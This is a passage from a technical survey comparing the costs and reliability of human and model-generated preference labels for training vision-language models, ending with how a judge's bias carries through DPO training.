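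The same paper compares this cost with that of LLaVA-RLHF's human labels, but its figures conflict. A table lists $0.50 per human-labelled sample, while the text puts GPT-4V's cost at about 1/45 of the human cost. Sun and colleagues, who created LLaVA-RLHF, report collecting 10,000 preferences for $3,000, or $0.30 each, which matches neither figure.

| Source of the human price | Price of a human label | Ratio to $0.004 |
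|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback paper, table | $0.50 | 125 |
| VLFeedback paper, text | $0.18 (implied) | 45 |
| LLaVA-RLHF paper | $0.30 | 75 |

The best-supported figure is $0.30, because it comes from the team that paid the workers. Li and colleagues don't explain in either passage of the VLFeedback paper how they arrived at their numbers.

All three ratios compare a human choice between two responses with a GPT-4V request that covers four. A usable pair costs about 360 times as much from a human ($0.30) as from GPT-4V ($0.0008). Part of that gap comes from the task design, because a person who ranked four responses to one image could also produce six pairs after studying the image once.

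### Paying for people's time

At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, $0.30 pays for 72 seconds. That may be enough to check a photograph for a dog, but comparing longer responses takes more time. One worked example in the LLaVA-RLHF instructions compares two descriptions of a crowded street, each two paragraphs long. To judge them correctly, a worker has to notice that nobody in the picture is holding an umbrella.

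Zhang and colleagues report that MM-RLHF annotators needed an average of over 8 minutes for a question with long answers, including the time to write down the reasons for their scores and rankings. At the same assumed wage, 8 minutes cost $2.00, or $0.50 per pair, since each query produced four pairs on average.

The estimated price is higher when calculated from the length of the whole project. If 50 annotators worked full time for two months, or about 340 hours each, they spent 17,000 hours on 120,000 pairs, which is 8.5 minutes and $2.13 per pair. This is closer to an upper limit because they may have worked part-time, but it includes the repeated annotation of poor-quality samples, which the 8-minute figure may leave out.

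Annotators with specialised knowledge cost far more. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered annotators $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a set of 5,211 preference pairs for testing judge models. They offered this rate partly because they needed people who could check answers in 30 college subjects. Three annotators judged each item.

A usable pair can cost much more than a single judgement, as their procedure for knowledge and mathematics questions shows. A model wrote ten responses to each question, and the team dropped the 20% of questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Annotators then checked the reasoning in a response with the correct final answer, and the team removed 40% of the remaining questions as a result. For every 100 questions, 80 reached the annotators, who made 240 judgements, and 48 became pairs, so each usable pair took five judgements.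 Assuming a judgement takes five minutes, it costs $21, and a usable pair costs $104.

A training set doesn't need such strict checks, so $104 is probably far above what most developers would pay. Yasunaga and colleagues also avoided paid judgements for more than half of their pairs. For short questions about images, for example, they took the correct answer from an existing dataset and added a wrong one.

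### Current model prices

Companies charge for model use by the token, with separate prices for input and output. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses Groq's price list as of July 2026; Groq is a company that hosts open models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) gives the list price of GPT-4o, an older closed model that accepts images as well as text.

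| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, text only | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B, text only | $0.29 | $0.59 |
| GPT-4o, text and images | $2.50 | $10.00 |

In the helpfulness experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, Qwen3-32B used about 280 input tokens and about 390 output tokens to compare two responses, which cost $0.0003. The same token counts would cost $0.0046 with GPT-4o, about 15 times as much, before adding an image.

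A judge model's written output can cost more than the images it reads. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning*, GPT-4o annotated 15% of a large collection of image-based training examples, for an estimated $3,340 to $4,320. Its written annotations accounted for at least half of that, and the images for 3% to 25%, depending on the level of detail at which OpenAI processed them. Low detail is cheaper, but the model may miss small objects. Submitting the requests in batches would have roughly halved the price. GPT-4o was profiling training examples rather than comparing responses, so a preference dataset would have a different mix of costs.

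These prices suggest that VLFeedback's figure of $0.004 per request may be too low. At GPT-4o's list price, $0.0036 buys 360 output tokens, or 30 to explain each of the 12 ratings, and leaves nothing for the image, guidelines and four responses that the model takes as input. This is only a rough check, because Li and colleagues used an earlier model with its own prices. With GPT-4o, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens would cost $0.011, nearly three times the published figure. At 4.8 usable pairs per request, a pair would still cost only about $0.002.

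### Allowing for wrong labels

Cheap labels are worth less if they are wrong more often. In the simplest model of error, every label has the same probability *e* of being wrong, regardless of the pair and of the other labels.

Score a label as +1 if it favours one kind of response, say the brief one, and −1 if it favours the other. Let *d* be the average score when all labels are correct. With errors, a fraction 1 − *e* of the labels keep their sign and a fraction *e* switch, so the average shrinks to (1 − *e*)*d* − *ed* = (1 − 2*e*)*d*. If *d* is small, the random variation between labels hardly changes. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring the smaller average equally well takes more of them:

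$$\frac{n_{\text{with errors}}}{n_{\text{without errors}}} \approx \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time and a model 25% of the time, rates that are assumed rather than measured. People then need 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many labels as a perfect labeller, and the model needs 1/0.5², or 4, times as many. The extra labels raise the effective cost of a human label from $0.50 to $0.78 and that of a model label from $0.004 to $0.016. The ratio of human to model cost therefore falls from 125 to about 49, or from 75 to about 29 at the better-supported human price of $0.30.

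If human labels cost $0.50 each, the model remains cheaper until its error rate reaches about 46%. If all errors were independent, a developer could use almost any judge slightly more accurate than a coin toss and make up for its errors by buying more labels.

The formula does not hold for systematic errors, which recur in the same direction on the same kind of case. If a judge always overlooks small animals, more labels from that judge will repeat the mistake.

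More labels also raise other costs because they lengthen training and may require more images and responses. Li and colleagues trained Silkie in up to 20 hours on 16 graphics processors. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that costs up to $640, about twice the price of all VLFeedback's labels.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources in a text-only experiment, spending the same amount on each and testing the resulting models. They trained three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO.

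An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the synthetic data by adopting a random persona, writing a conversation or a post, and producing two candidate responses. Qwen3-32B compared the candidates 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided the label. A pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Nearly all of this went to judging. The helpfulness conversations cost $16 to write and $1,053 to judge. Using a single vote would have reduced the cost to about $0.0005 per pair but made the labels noisier.

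The price of human data is less certain. The team used $1.30 per sample, based on an earlier project in which crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. This figure is an estimate of the cost of commissioning similar data now, not the original cost of the datasets in the experiment. At these prices, $100 buys 76 human samples or about 9,800 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

The main budgets ran from $100 to $1,000, with an extra level of $13,000 for human data. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which gpt-oss-20b preferred the trained model's answer.

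Models trained on synthetic data made most of their helpfulness gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, but Olmo got worse. Its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that extra pairs added little new information because they all came from one small generator and one judge.

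The best human source for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared responses under explicit guidelines. Models trained on up to $1,000 worth of this data performed about as well as before. With $13,000 worth, Llama and Qwen surpassed their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. The team tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so the human data may have caught up at well under $13,000.

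Human data didn't match synthetic data on summarisation at any budget. Small amounts even made Qwen worse. Its win rate was 41% before training, 20% after $300 of human data, 42% after $7,800 and 53% after $15,600. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data had raised it higher than that. One explanation is that a small dataset disrupts the model's existing ability without being large enough to improve it.

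The choice of human source also mattered. Preferences in SHP, another dataset in the experiment, are inferred from Reddit comment scores. Models trained on it did worse than untrained ones in all three families. These labels are cheap, but they measure something other than helpfulness, since a comment may score well because it is funny or because many people saw it.

### Mixing human and synthetic data

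Splitting a budget between the two sources produces a very uneven dataset. If a fraction α of the money goes to human data, the numbers of samples are in the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

where *c* is the price per sample. A human helpfulness sample costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. Even with 90% of the money spent on people, the dataset has 14.4 synthetic samples for every human one. The team therefore tested mixtures in which human data took 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget.

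On average, the mixtures did not beat the better of the two pure sources, and some did worse than both. For Llama on summarisation, the best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data, while the mixtures reached 52% to 56%. The closest to an exception was Qwen on helpfulness, where some individual runs slightly exceeded the best result from human data, but the averages did not.

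The loss is surprising because a $13,000 budget split 99 to 1 still buys 9,900 human helpfulness samples, almost as many as in the all-human run, plus about 12,700 synthetic ones. The synthetic samples cost $130, and that spending alone would have produced much of the synthetic gain. The loss must therefore come from training on both together, not from having too little of either. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that each source diluted the other, but they varied only the proportions and did not choose which cases people should label.

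### How far the fixed-budget results apply

The dollar amounts depend on the assumed prices, but the ranking of the sources is fairly stable. When the team redrew the human curves with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per sample, the overall pattern stayed the same. At LLaVA-RLHF's price of $0.30 per sample, the 10,000 human samples would cost $3,000 instead of $13,000, but human data would still be about 30 times as expensive as synthetic helpfulness data.

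A greater concern is that a language model scored the results. The win rates measure gpt-oss-20b's preferences, and the synthetic labels also came from a language model. If the two models share biases that people don't, such as favoring a certain style, the synthetic data has an unfair advantage. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task and agreed with gpt-oss-20b roughly as often as with each other, but this is a small sample. Synthetic data also produced shorter answers than human data, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

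The experiment provides little evidence about mistakes in reading images. No judge had to look for a dog or count people, and a model can be good at comparing prose but bad at those tasks. Synthetic data may also stop helping at a different point for vision-language models. VLFeedback's labels cost about $330, which would fall within the range where the text models were improving, and Silkie's MM-Vet score was still rising when the data ran out.

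### Cost per improvement on a vision-language model

*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison for images. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 preference samples from VLFeedback and, separately, on the 10,000 human-labelled samples from LLaVA-RLHF. They were testing a training method that gives less weight to pairs in which the better response is easy to identify, but they also report results with ordinary DPO.

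| Test | Before training | VLFeedback, DPO | LLaVA-RLHF, DPO | VLFeedback, DA-DPO | LLaVA-RLHF, DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, AMBER | 36.4% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 29.7% | 27.6% |
| Coverage, AMBER | 51.0% | 55.1% | 50.8% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| Invented objects, Object HalBench | 54.7% | 49.0% | 58.3% | 48.3% | 48.0% |
| Hallucinations, MMHal-Bench | 57% | 65% | 57% | 53% | 59% |
| MME perception | 1,510.7 | 1,368.5 | 1,415.9 | 1,422.7 | 1,464.1 |

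The human labels reduced hallucinations on AMBER slightly more, while the GPT-4V labels led to more complete descriptions.

The two sets of labels differ much more in price than in results. The human labels cost $3,000, while VLFeedback's GPT-4V labels cost at most about $40, even if each pair came from a different instruction. With ordinary DPO, reducing the hallucination rate on AMBER by one percentage point therefore cost about $21 with GPT-4V's labels and $1,100 with human ones. With DA-DPO, it cost $6 and $340. On Object HalBench, the human labels made the model worse under ordinary DPO, so a price per improvement can't be calculated, but they helped under DA-DPO. A better training method can change the value of labels that a developer has already bought.

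These figures are averages over one dataset size, and later gains may cost more than $6 a point or never come. The two datasets also differ in more than the labeller.

### Costs outside the price per label

Human annotators and automatic systems both need written instructions. In several pilot rounds, Yasunaga and colleagues found that some annotators were marking down details that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team told them to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous judgements on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. For automatic systems, someone has to write prompts, such as the ones DecompGen uses to extract claims. Developers pay for this work once, so it adds more to the cost per pair when the dataset is small.

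Auditing labels can cost more than collecting them. To check GPT-4V's ratings, Li and colleagues had two groups of three volunteers each compare 200 pairs of responses, which comes to 1,200 human judgements if every member of a group judged all 200. At LLaVA-RLHF's price of $0.30 each, those judgements would have cost $360, compared with about $330 for the whole of VLFeedback. Human-labelled datasets need checking too. A price for MM-RLHF based only on annotation minutes leaves out the time experts spent reviewing the work.

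Systems with several expert models take more computing and maintenance. DecompGen runs several models to score one response, and Anyprefer may repeat its judging when a pair gets a low rating. Even CLIP-DPO, whose scorer has no fee per request, wastes a lot of work, because only about a quarter of the captioned images yielded a caption pair for training.

Developers can lower some costs by reusing labels. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on their $3,000 of human preferences, then used it to score responses to 72,000 prompts. The human labels therefore cost about $0.04 per prompt, plus the computing. Zhang and colleagues hope to make human annotation cheaper in a similar way, by using their reward model for part of the annotators' work.

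## What agreement with human annotators shows

Developers who use model-generated labels usually defend them by showing that the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Agreement is easy to measure because it requires only two sets of labels for the same pairs. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer for every pair, which developers often don't have.

The VLFeedback paper defends GPT-4V in this way. Li and colleagues drew 200 pairs of responses at random from the whole dataset and another 200 from its safety prompts. Two groups of volunteers compared the responses using the same guidelines as GPT-4V.

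| Pairs | People with people | People with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76% | 76% |
| Safety | 69% | 71% |

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can serve as a reliable proxy for human annotators. With 200 pairs, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a large gap between GPT-4V and the volunteers is unlikely, but a gap of several points is possible. The rates are also less impressive than they look, because two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.52 for the 76% rate and 0.38 for the 69% rate, assuming that the first and second responses in a pair are preferred equally often.

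The result also depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. VLFeedback's responses came from models whose average ratings ranged from 2.35 to 4.70 out of 5, so a random sample probably includes many pairs in which one response is plainly better. Two responses from the same model are often closer in quality, so both rates could be lower for on-policy pairs.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every pair has one correct label, and two labellers find it with probabilities $a$ and $b$. If they make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

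$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 2A - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)$$

An agreement rate of 76% makes the left side of the second equation 0.52. This fits two labellers who are each 86% accurate, since 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.52. It also fits a pair with accuracies of 95% and 79%, or 100% and 76%. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which labeller is more accurate.

The agreement rate between people helps narrow down GPT-4V's accuracy. If the two groups of volunteers were equally accurate, their 76% agreement implies that each was 86% accurate, and GPT-4V's 76% agreement with them implies that it was 86% accurate too. Even if the agreement rate between the volunteers were exact, the margin of error in GPT-4V's agreement rate would allow it an accuracy between 78% and 94%.

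This calculation fails if the labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose 15% of the pairs depend on something small or dark, such as a black dog in the shade under the café table, and both labellers always get these wrong. On the other 85% of pairs, each is right 83% of the time, independently of the other. They still agree on 76% of all pairs, but each is right on only 71%. Two labellers who always choose the longer response would agree every time, even when it is worse.

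People and judge models could plausibly make the same errors. Both may be too lenient toward a fluent, detailed response, and volunteers without medical training may be no better than GPT-4V at spotting a wrong statement about a scan. Li and colleagues couldn't find such shared errors by examining disagreements, because two labellers who make the same mistake give the same label.

An overall agreement rate can also hide a systematic error on an uncommon kind of pair. Suppose 5% of pairs depend on the wording of a sign and GPT-4V gets all of them wrong, while people remain 86% accurate. Agreement on these pairs would be 14% instead of 76%, but the overall rate would drop by only three points, which is half the margin of error. Tests with known errors, such as the altered captions that Ouali and colleagues used for CLIP, can reveal such weaknesses, but only for the kinds of error included in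 the test.

### How reliable the human labels are

Agreement between human annotators depends on their instructions. Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, which raised unanimity on correctness from 61% to 75% and the share of two-response comparisons with no disagreement from 63% to 75%.

The correctness figures aren't directly comparable with VLFeedback's 76%, because three people judged each item. When three people answer yes or no and aren't unanimous, one of the three pairs still agrees. With a unanimity rate of $U$, the average agreement between two annotators is therefore $U + (1-U)/3$, which is 74% before the new instructions and 83% after. If the annotators' errors were independent, each annotator's accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%, and the accuracy of a majority vote rose from about 94% to 98%.

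Some of this improvement may come from asking annotators an easier question. Annotators who ignore minor errors no longer disagree about whether a bicycle is dark blue or black, but their labels don't record those errors. The new instructions also told annotators to count major omissions, so "this is a photo of a person" would no longer pass as a detailed caption. This change probably made the labels more useful.

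*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2024) compared agreement across eight kinds of task, using 100 pairs and ten annotators for each. It measured agreement first for simple choices and then with written feedback, which described each response's strengths and weaknesses and suggested improvements. Six of the tasks are shown here.

| Task | Choice only | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | 73.2% | 74.1% |
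| Text and image in, text out | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text and video in, text out | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text and audio in, text out | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Text in, image out | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Text in, audio out | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Adding an image to the question lowered agreement by more than ten points. Asking annotators for written feedback recovered most of that loss, possibly because they look at the image more carefully when they have to explain what is wrong with a response. However, the annotation also used models such as GPT-4o, so these figures may not measure agreement between people alone.

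These differences weaken the usual defence of model labels, which is that models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. A judge model that agreed with people on 63% of image questions would match the human rate for simple choices but fall well short of the rate with written feedback. A developer can make a judge look as good as people by giving annotators poor instructions, because that lowers the rate at which they agree with each other.

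Published human labels can also look more reliable than ordinary annotation because benchmark developers remove the difficult cases. *Omni-Reward* discarded 23% of its items for invalid criteria, then removed the 15% with conflicting preferences. If the 15% is a share of what was left, about 65% of the original items remained. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, which needs dependable answers, but a judge's score on the remaining items is weak evidence of how it would handle the ones that divided the annotators.

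Ties have a similar effect. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 75.6% of *Omni-Reward*'s image questions when the test left out ties, and on 61.7% when the test included ties and GPT-4o could also answer "tie". Guessing correctly is harder with three options, but the drop suggests that GPT-4o often picked a winner where the annotators chose a tie, or the reverse. When a judge labels a tie as a win in a preference dataset, the resulting training pair has an arbitrary label.

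### Correctness and taste

Converting agreement into accuracy makes sense only for questions of fact, because a question of taste, such as how detailed a description should be, may have no correct label.

A judge can even agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are at judging descriptions. If 60% of people prefer the detailed description of the café and 40% prefer the other, as in the earlier example, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always chooses the detailed description agrees with a random person 60% of the time.

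The volunteers in the VLFeedback test judged overall quality, which depends on both factual accuracy and taste. GPT-4V might have matched them on both, or it might have been better than the volunteers at predicting popular taste and worse at finding errors.

In Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues test correctness separately from preference. Some pairs of long responses test correctness and contain one correct response and one incorrect response. Others test preference and contain two correct responses or two incorrect ones. They excluded comparisons on which all three annotators gave different answers or the majority saw no difference.

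| Judge model | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.6% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 53.3% | 55.2% |

All eight models in the study, including the three not shown here, did better on preference than on correctness. For any one model, the gap could be partly due to chance, and leaving out the most contested comparisons made the preference pairs easier. Still, developers who want fewer hallucinations depend mainly on correctness judgements, and the best of these models judged correctness accurately less than two-thirds of the time. An agreement rate for overall quality would have made the models look more suitable for reducing hallucinations than they were.

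### The case for human labels in MM-RLHF

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the VLFeedback team. They chose human annotators because they expected models to miss fine differences, and they also thought GPT-4o couldn't score responses or explain a ranking to a professional standard.

Some of the team's evidence comes from faulty questions that the annotators caught. GPT-4o ranked another model's wrong solution first on a geometry problem that gave too little information. It also ranked the answers to a multiple-choice question whose options conflicted with the question, and gave a plausible justification. These examples show a real weakness, but not how common it is, because the team selected them to illustrate its point.

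The team also tested models on 10 examples drawn at random from each category of MM-RLHF. The annotators had ranked several responses for each example, which gives 170 pairs in total. ACC is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the response that the annotators ranked higher, and ACC+ is the share of examples in which it gets every pair right. ACC+ is much stricter. A model that is right on 74% of pairs, with independent errors, would get every pair right in only 30% of examples with four pairs.

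Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with their 7-billion-parameter reward model, which writes a critique of each response before scoring it. They also tested the reward model with its critiques replaced by ones based on the annotators' comments. Each cell gives ACC, then ACC+.

| Category | GPT-4o | Reward model | Reward model with human critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 69%, 20% | 93%, 70% | 100%, 100% |
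| Long answers | 95%, 90% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Short answers | 56%, 40% | 71%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Safety | 72%, 33% | 66%, 17% | 69%, 17% |
| Video | 80%, 60% | 92%, 80% | 92%, 90% |
| **Overall** | **74%, 50%** | **85%, 67%** | **93%, 87%** |

GPT-4o's overall ACC of 74% is almost the same as GPT-4V's 76% agreement in the VLFeedback test. Li and colleagues take the VLFeedback figure as a sign that the judge can stand in for people, while Zhang and colleagues take the GPT-4o figure as a sign that it can't. Much of the disagreement comes from the standard of comparison. Li and colleagues compared the judge with a second group of people. Zhang and colleagues treated the annotators' rankings as the correct answers and report no results for a second group of experts. If such a group had agreed with the first on 76% of the pairs, GPT-4o would have matched the annotators' rankings about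 as well as other experts did.

The pairs also differ. MM-RLHF's responses come from strong models and are probably harder to tell apart than VLFeedback's, so 74% on MM-RLHF may be a better result than 76% on VLFeedback.

The results by category don't fit the argument about fine distinctions very well. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 95% of the pairs with long answers, which take a person more than eight minutes per question, but on only 56% of those with short answers. The sample is too small to rely on, however. The ACC+ figures are consistent with a total of only 46 examples, six of them about safety, so the overall ACC+ of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the agreement rates held in a larger sample, a developer could use GPT-4o for the labels that take longest and save the annotators for questions with short answers.

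With human critiques, the team's reward model reached 93% and 87%, which the paper rounds to about 90%. These figures don't show how GPT-4o would do with the same help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that good critiques are vital to a reward model. However, the annotators had written the comments behind these critiques to justify the same rankings that the test uses as its answers. A critique that points out that a response has miscounted the people leaves the model little to do except score the response. The experiment suggests that this reward model goes wrong mainly in examining responses, and seldom in scoring them once they have been examined well.

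Critiques also helped during training. A version of the reward model trained only on the rankings reached an ACC of 75%. Training it to reproduce the annotators' short comments as well raised this to 79%, and having GPT-4o expand the comments first raised it to 85%. GPT-4o had instructions to add no new claims, so the judgements still came from the annotators.

The reward model's lead over GPT-4o does not hold on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark from another team. GPT-4o averaged 62.4% there across three kinds of task, and the reward model averaged 50.2%. The gap was 17 points on the hallucination pairs. The reward model was trained on MM-RLHF, so its high score on the 170 pairs partly reflects how well it had learned what these annotators tended to prefer.

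Zhang and colleagues also had a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision write eight responses to each prompt, ranked them with various reward models, and trained the model on the resulting pairs. It improved far less than it did with the human-labelled dataset. But the human-labelled pairs contained responses from stronger models, so LLaVA-OneVision may have gained from better responses as well as better labels. On some difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight of its own responses were wrong, so no labeller could have picked a correct one.

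### Judge models on reward benchmarks

Larger benchmarks give a fuller picture than 170 pairs. The closed models in the table below all date from 2024. Frontier models have improved greatly since then, so the 2024 models' scores are more useful for comparing types of task than for predicting how a 2026 judge would perform. The table also includes two newer scorers. Omni-RewardModel-BT is a reward model that the *Omni-Reward* team trained on 317,000 preference pairs. The Qwen3-VL probe, from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), is a small scoring layer that uses the internal activity of an open vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues, who wrote that paper, are a different team from the one behind VLFeedback.

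| Model | VL-RewardBench, overall | Hallucination pairs | Reasoning pairs | Multimodal RewardBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.2% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 76.3% | 94.2% | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL probe, 32B | 72.4% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 73.3% |

The last two models' scores on Multimodal RewardBench leave out its toxicity pairs, which were hard for every judge. Without those pairs, GPT-4o scores 72.8%, so the probe's lead is too small to mean much. The probe's 6.6-point lead on VL-RewardBench is more convincing. However, Qwen3-VL may do better as a judge that writes out its verdicts than with a small scoring layer. On a third benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, the same model scored 64.6% as a judge, compared with 59.9% for the probe.

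Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for first among the closed models on one benchmark but trails the other two closed models by more than ten points on the second. Omni-RewardModel-BT trails GPT-4o by ten points on reasoning but is nearly perfect on hallucination pairs, possibly because its training data includes 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, which targets hallucination. A single accuracy figure is therefore a weak basis for choosing a judge for a different mix of pairs.

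Scores well below chance can indicate systematic errors. Multimodal RewardBench has 508 pairs about social bias, many of which ask questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor. The correct answer is "unclear". Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 94.5% of the time, but the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chose it only 20.9% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 20.1%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

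A high score can be just as misleading. On the same bias pairs, the smallest Qwen3-VL probe, built on a 2-billion-parameter model, scored 99.8%, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues traced the gap to response length. Both probes' scores on these pairs followed length, but in opposite directions. The smaller probe leads on the whole benchmark, 70.8% to 65.9%, only because of the bias pairs. On the five categories that the team considers meaningful for its probes, the larger one leads 65.8% to 60.2%.

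### Benchmark accuracy and the choice of outputs

A benchmark measures whether a scorer agrees with people about responses that other models wrote. A developer who builds on-policy pairs needs a scorer that can find the best of several responses from the model in training. Li and colleagues tested whether agreement on the benchmark predicts this ability. They generated 16 responses to each of 2,500 prompts with Qwen3-VL models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, and had each scorer choose one. The prompts covered captioning, mathematics, college-level questions, and difficult questions about photographs.

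Benchmark accuracy didn't predict which probe would help most. On the difficult questions about photographs, the most common of the 8-billion-parameter model's 16 answers was wrong for 32% of the prompts. The larger probe is the better judge on the meaningful benchmark categories, but choosing answers with it raised accuracy by 7.2 points over taking the most common answer, while choosing with the smaller probe raised it by 10.8. Scoring each answer by the probability an untrained model assigned to it raised accuracy by 9.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the smaller probe's result.

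The team also trained one probe on the half of a set of altered captions that changed CLIP's score most, and another on the half that changed it least. The probes scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench but 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, so a developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have missed the difference between them.

In the clearest case, the team replaced the altered captions with 3,462 pairs of the Qwen3-VL models' own responses, which an automatic check had marked as right or wrong. The probe trained on these pairs scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the two probes in the photograph test. Yet choosing captions with it reduced the share that mentioned a nonexistent object by 5.1 points relative to the model's default caption, while the probes trained on altered captions brought no improvement. An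 important limitation is that the same object check supplied the caption labels for training and measured the outcome. The result shows fewer mentions of absent objects from a fixed list, but it doesn't establish that the captions were more accurate in general.

Benchmarks still have some use despite these findings. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which judge models' accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation above 0.9 with how well they selected answers to college-level questions. That research covered judges that write out their verdicts, while the new experiments mostly concern small probes. Even when the correlation is strong across judges of very different quality, the benchmark can be a poor predictor of which of two judges will select answers better if their scores are within a few points of each other.

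A method that selects good responses does not necessarily produce useful training pairs. The team trained a Qwen3-VL model with DPO on pairs of the model's own captions. The share of captions with a nonexistent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs picked by a probe, 41.4% with verified pairs, and 41.2% with pairs picked at random. Random pairs, which need no scorer, therefore gave more than half of the best improvement. The verified pairs did no better than random ones, even though they had produced the best probe for choosing captions.

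## How an expert model's errors reach the trained model

The harm done by a judge model that mislabels 15% of pairs depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Training largely averages out random mistakes. But if the judge always favours the longer response, each new label repeats the same mistake, and the trained model learns to write longer responses. This difference follows from the DPO equations.

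### Bias and random error in the DPO loss

Suppose an expert model overvalues or undervalues each response by an amount $b$, so that it labels pairs as if the reward were $r + b$. Write $\Delta r$ for the true difference in reward between two responses and $\Delta b$ for the difference in bias. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expert prefers the first response with probability

$$q = \sigma(\Delta r + \Delta b)$$

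If the expert labels this pair many times, and the model in training gives the same preference a probability $p$, the average DPO loss on the pair is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this loss is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only when $p = q$. With unlimited data, DPO therefore settles where the model reproduces the expert's choices, including the wrong ones. The solution has the same form as the one for correct labels, $\pi^*$, with $r + b$ in place of $r$:

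$$\pi_b(y \mid m,x) = \frac{1}{Z_b(m,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)\, e^{(r+b)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi^*(y \mid m,x)\, e^{b/\beta}$$

More labels from the same expert bring the model closer to $\pi_b$ but do not remove the factor $e^{b/\beta}$. A bias that is equal for every response to a prompt cancels out, because only differences between responses matter. A small $\beta$ magnifies any bias that does not cancel. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Cao and colleagues and Ouali and colleagues both used, a 0.2 difference in bias between two responses changes their relative odds by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

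Random errors, by contrast, weaken the preference but don't reverse it if the probability $e$ that each label flips is below one half. They multiply the distance of $q$ from 50% by $1-2e$, the same factor as in the calculation of the effect of wrong labels.

Suppose an accurate description of the café has 40 words, and another has 70 words and wrongly adds the dog. The accurate one earns 1 more point of reward, the untrained model produces the two equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.5. One labeller flips 20% of its labels at random. Another adds 0.05 points per word, so the longer description gains 1.5 points on the accurate one and ends up half a point ahead.

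| Labels | Labels for the accurate description | Difference the model learns | Accurate description after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | 1.0 | 88% |
| 20% flipped at random | 64% | 0.57 | 76% |
| Length bonus | 38% | −0.5 | 27% |

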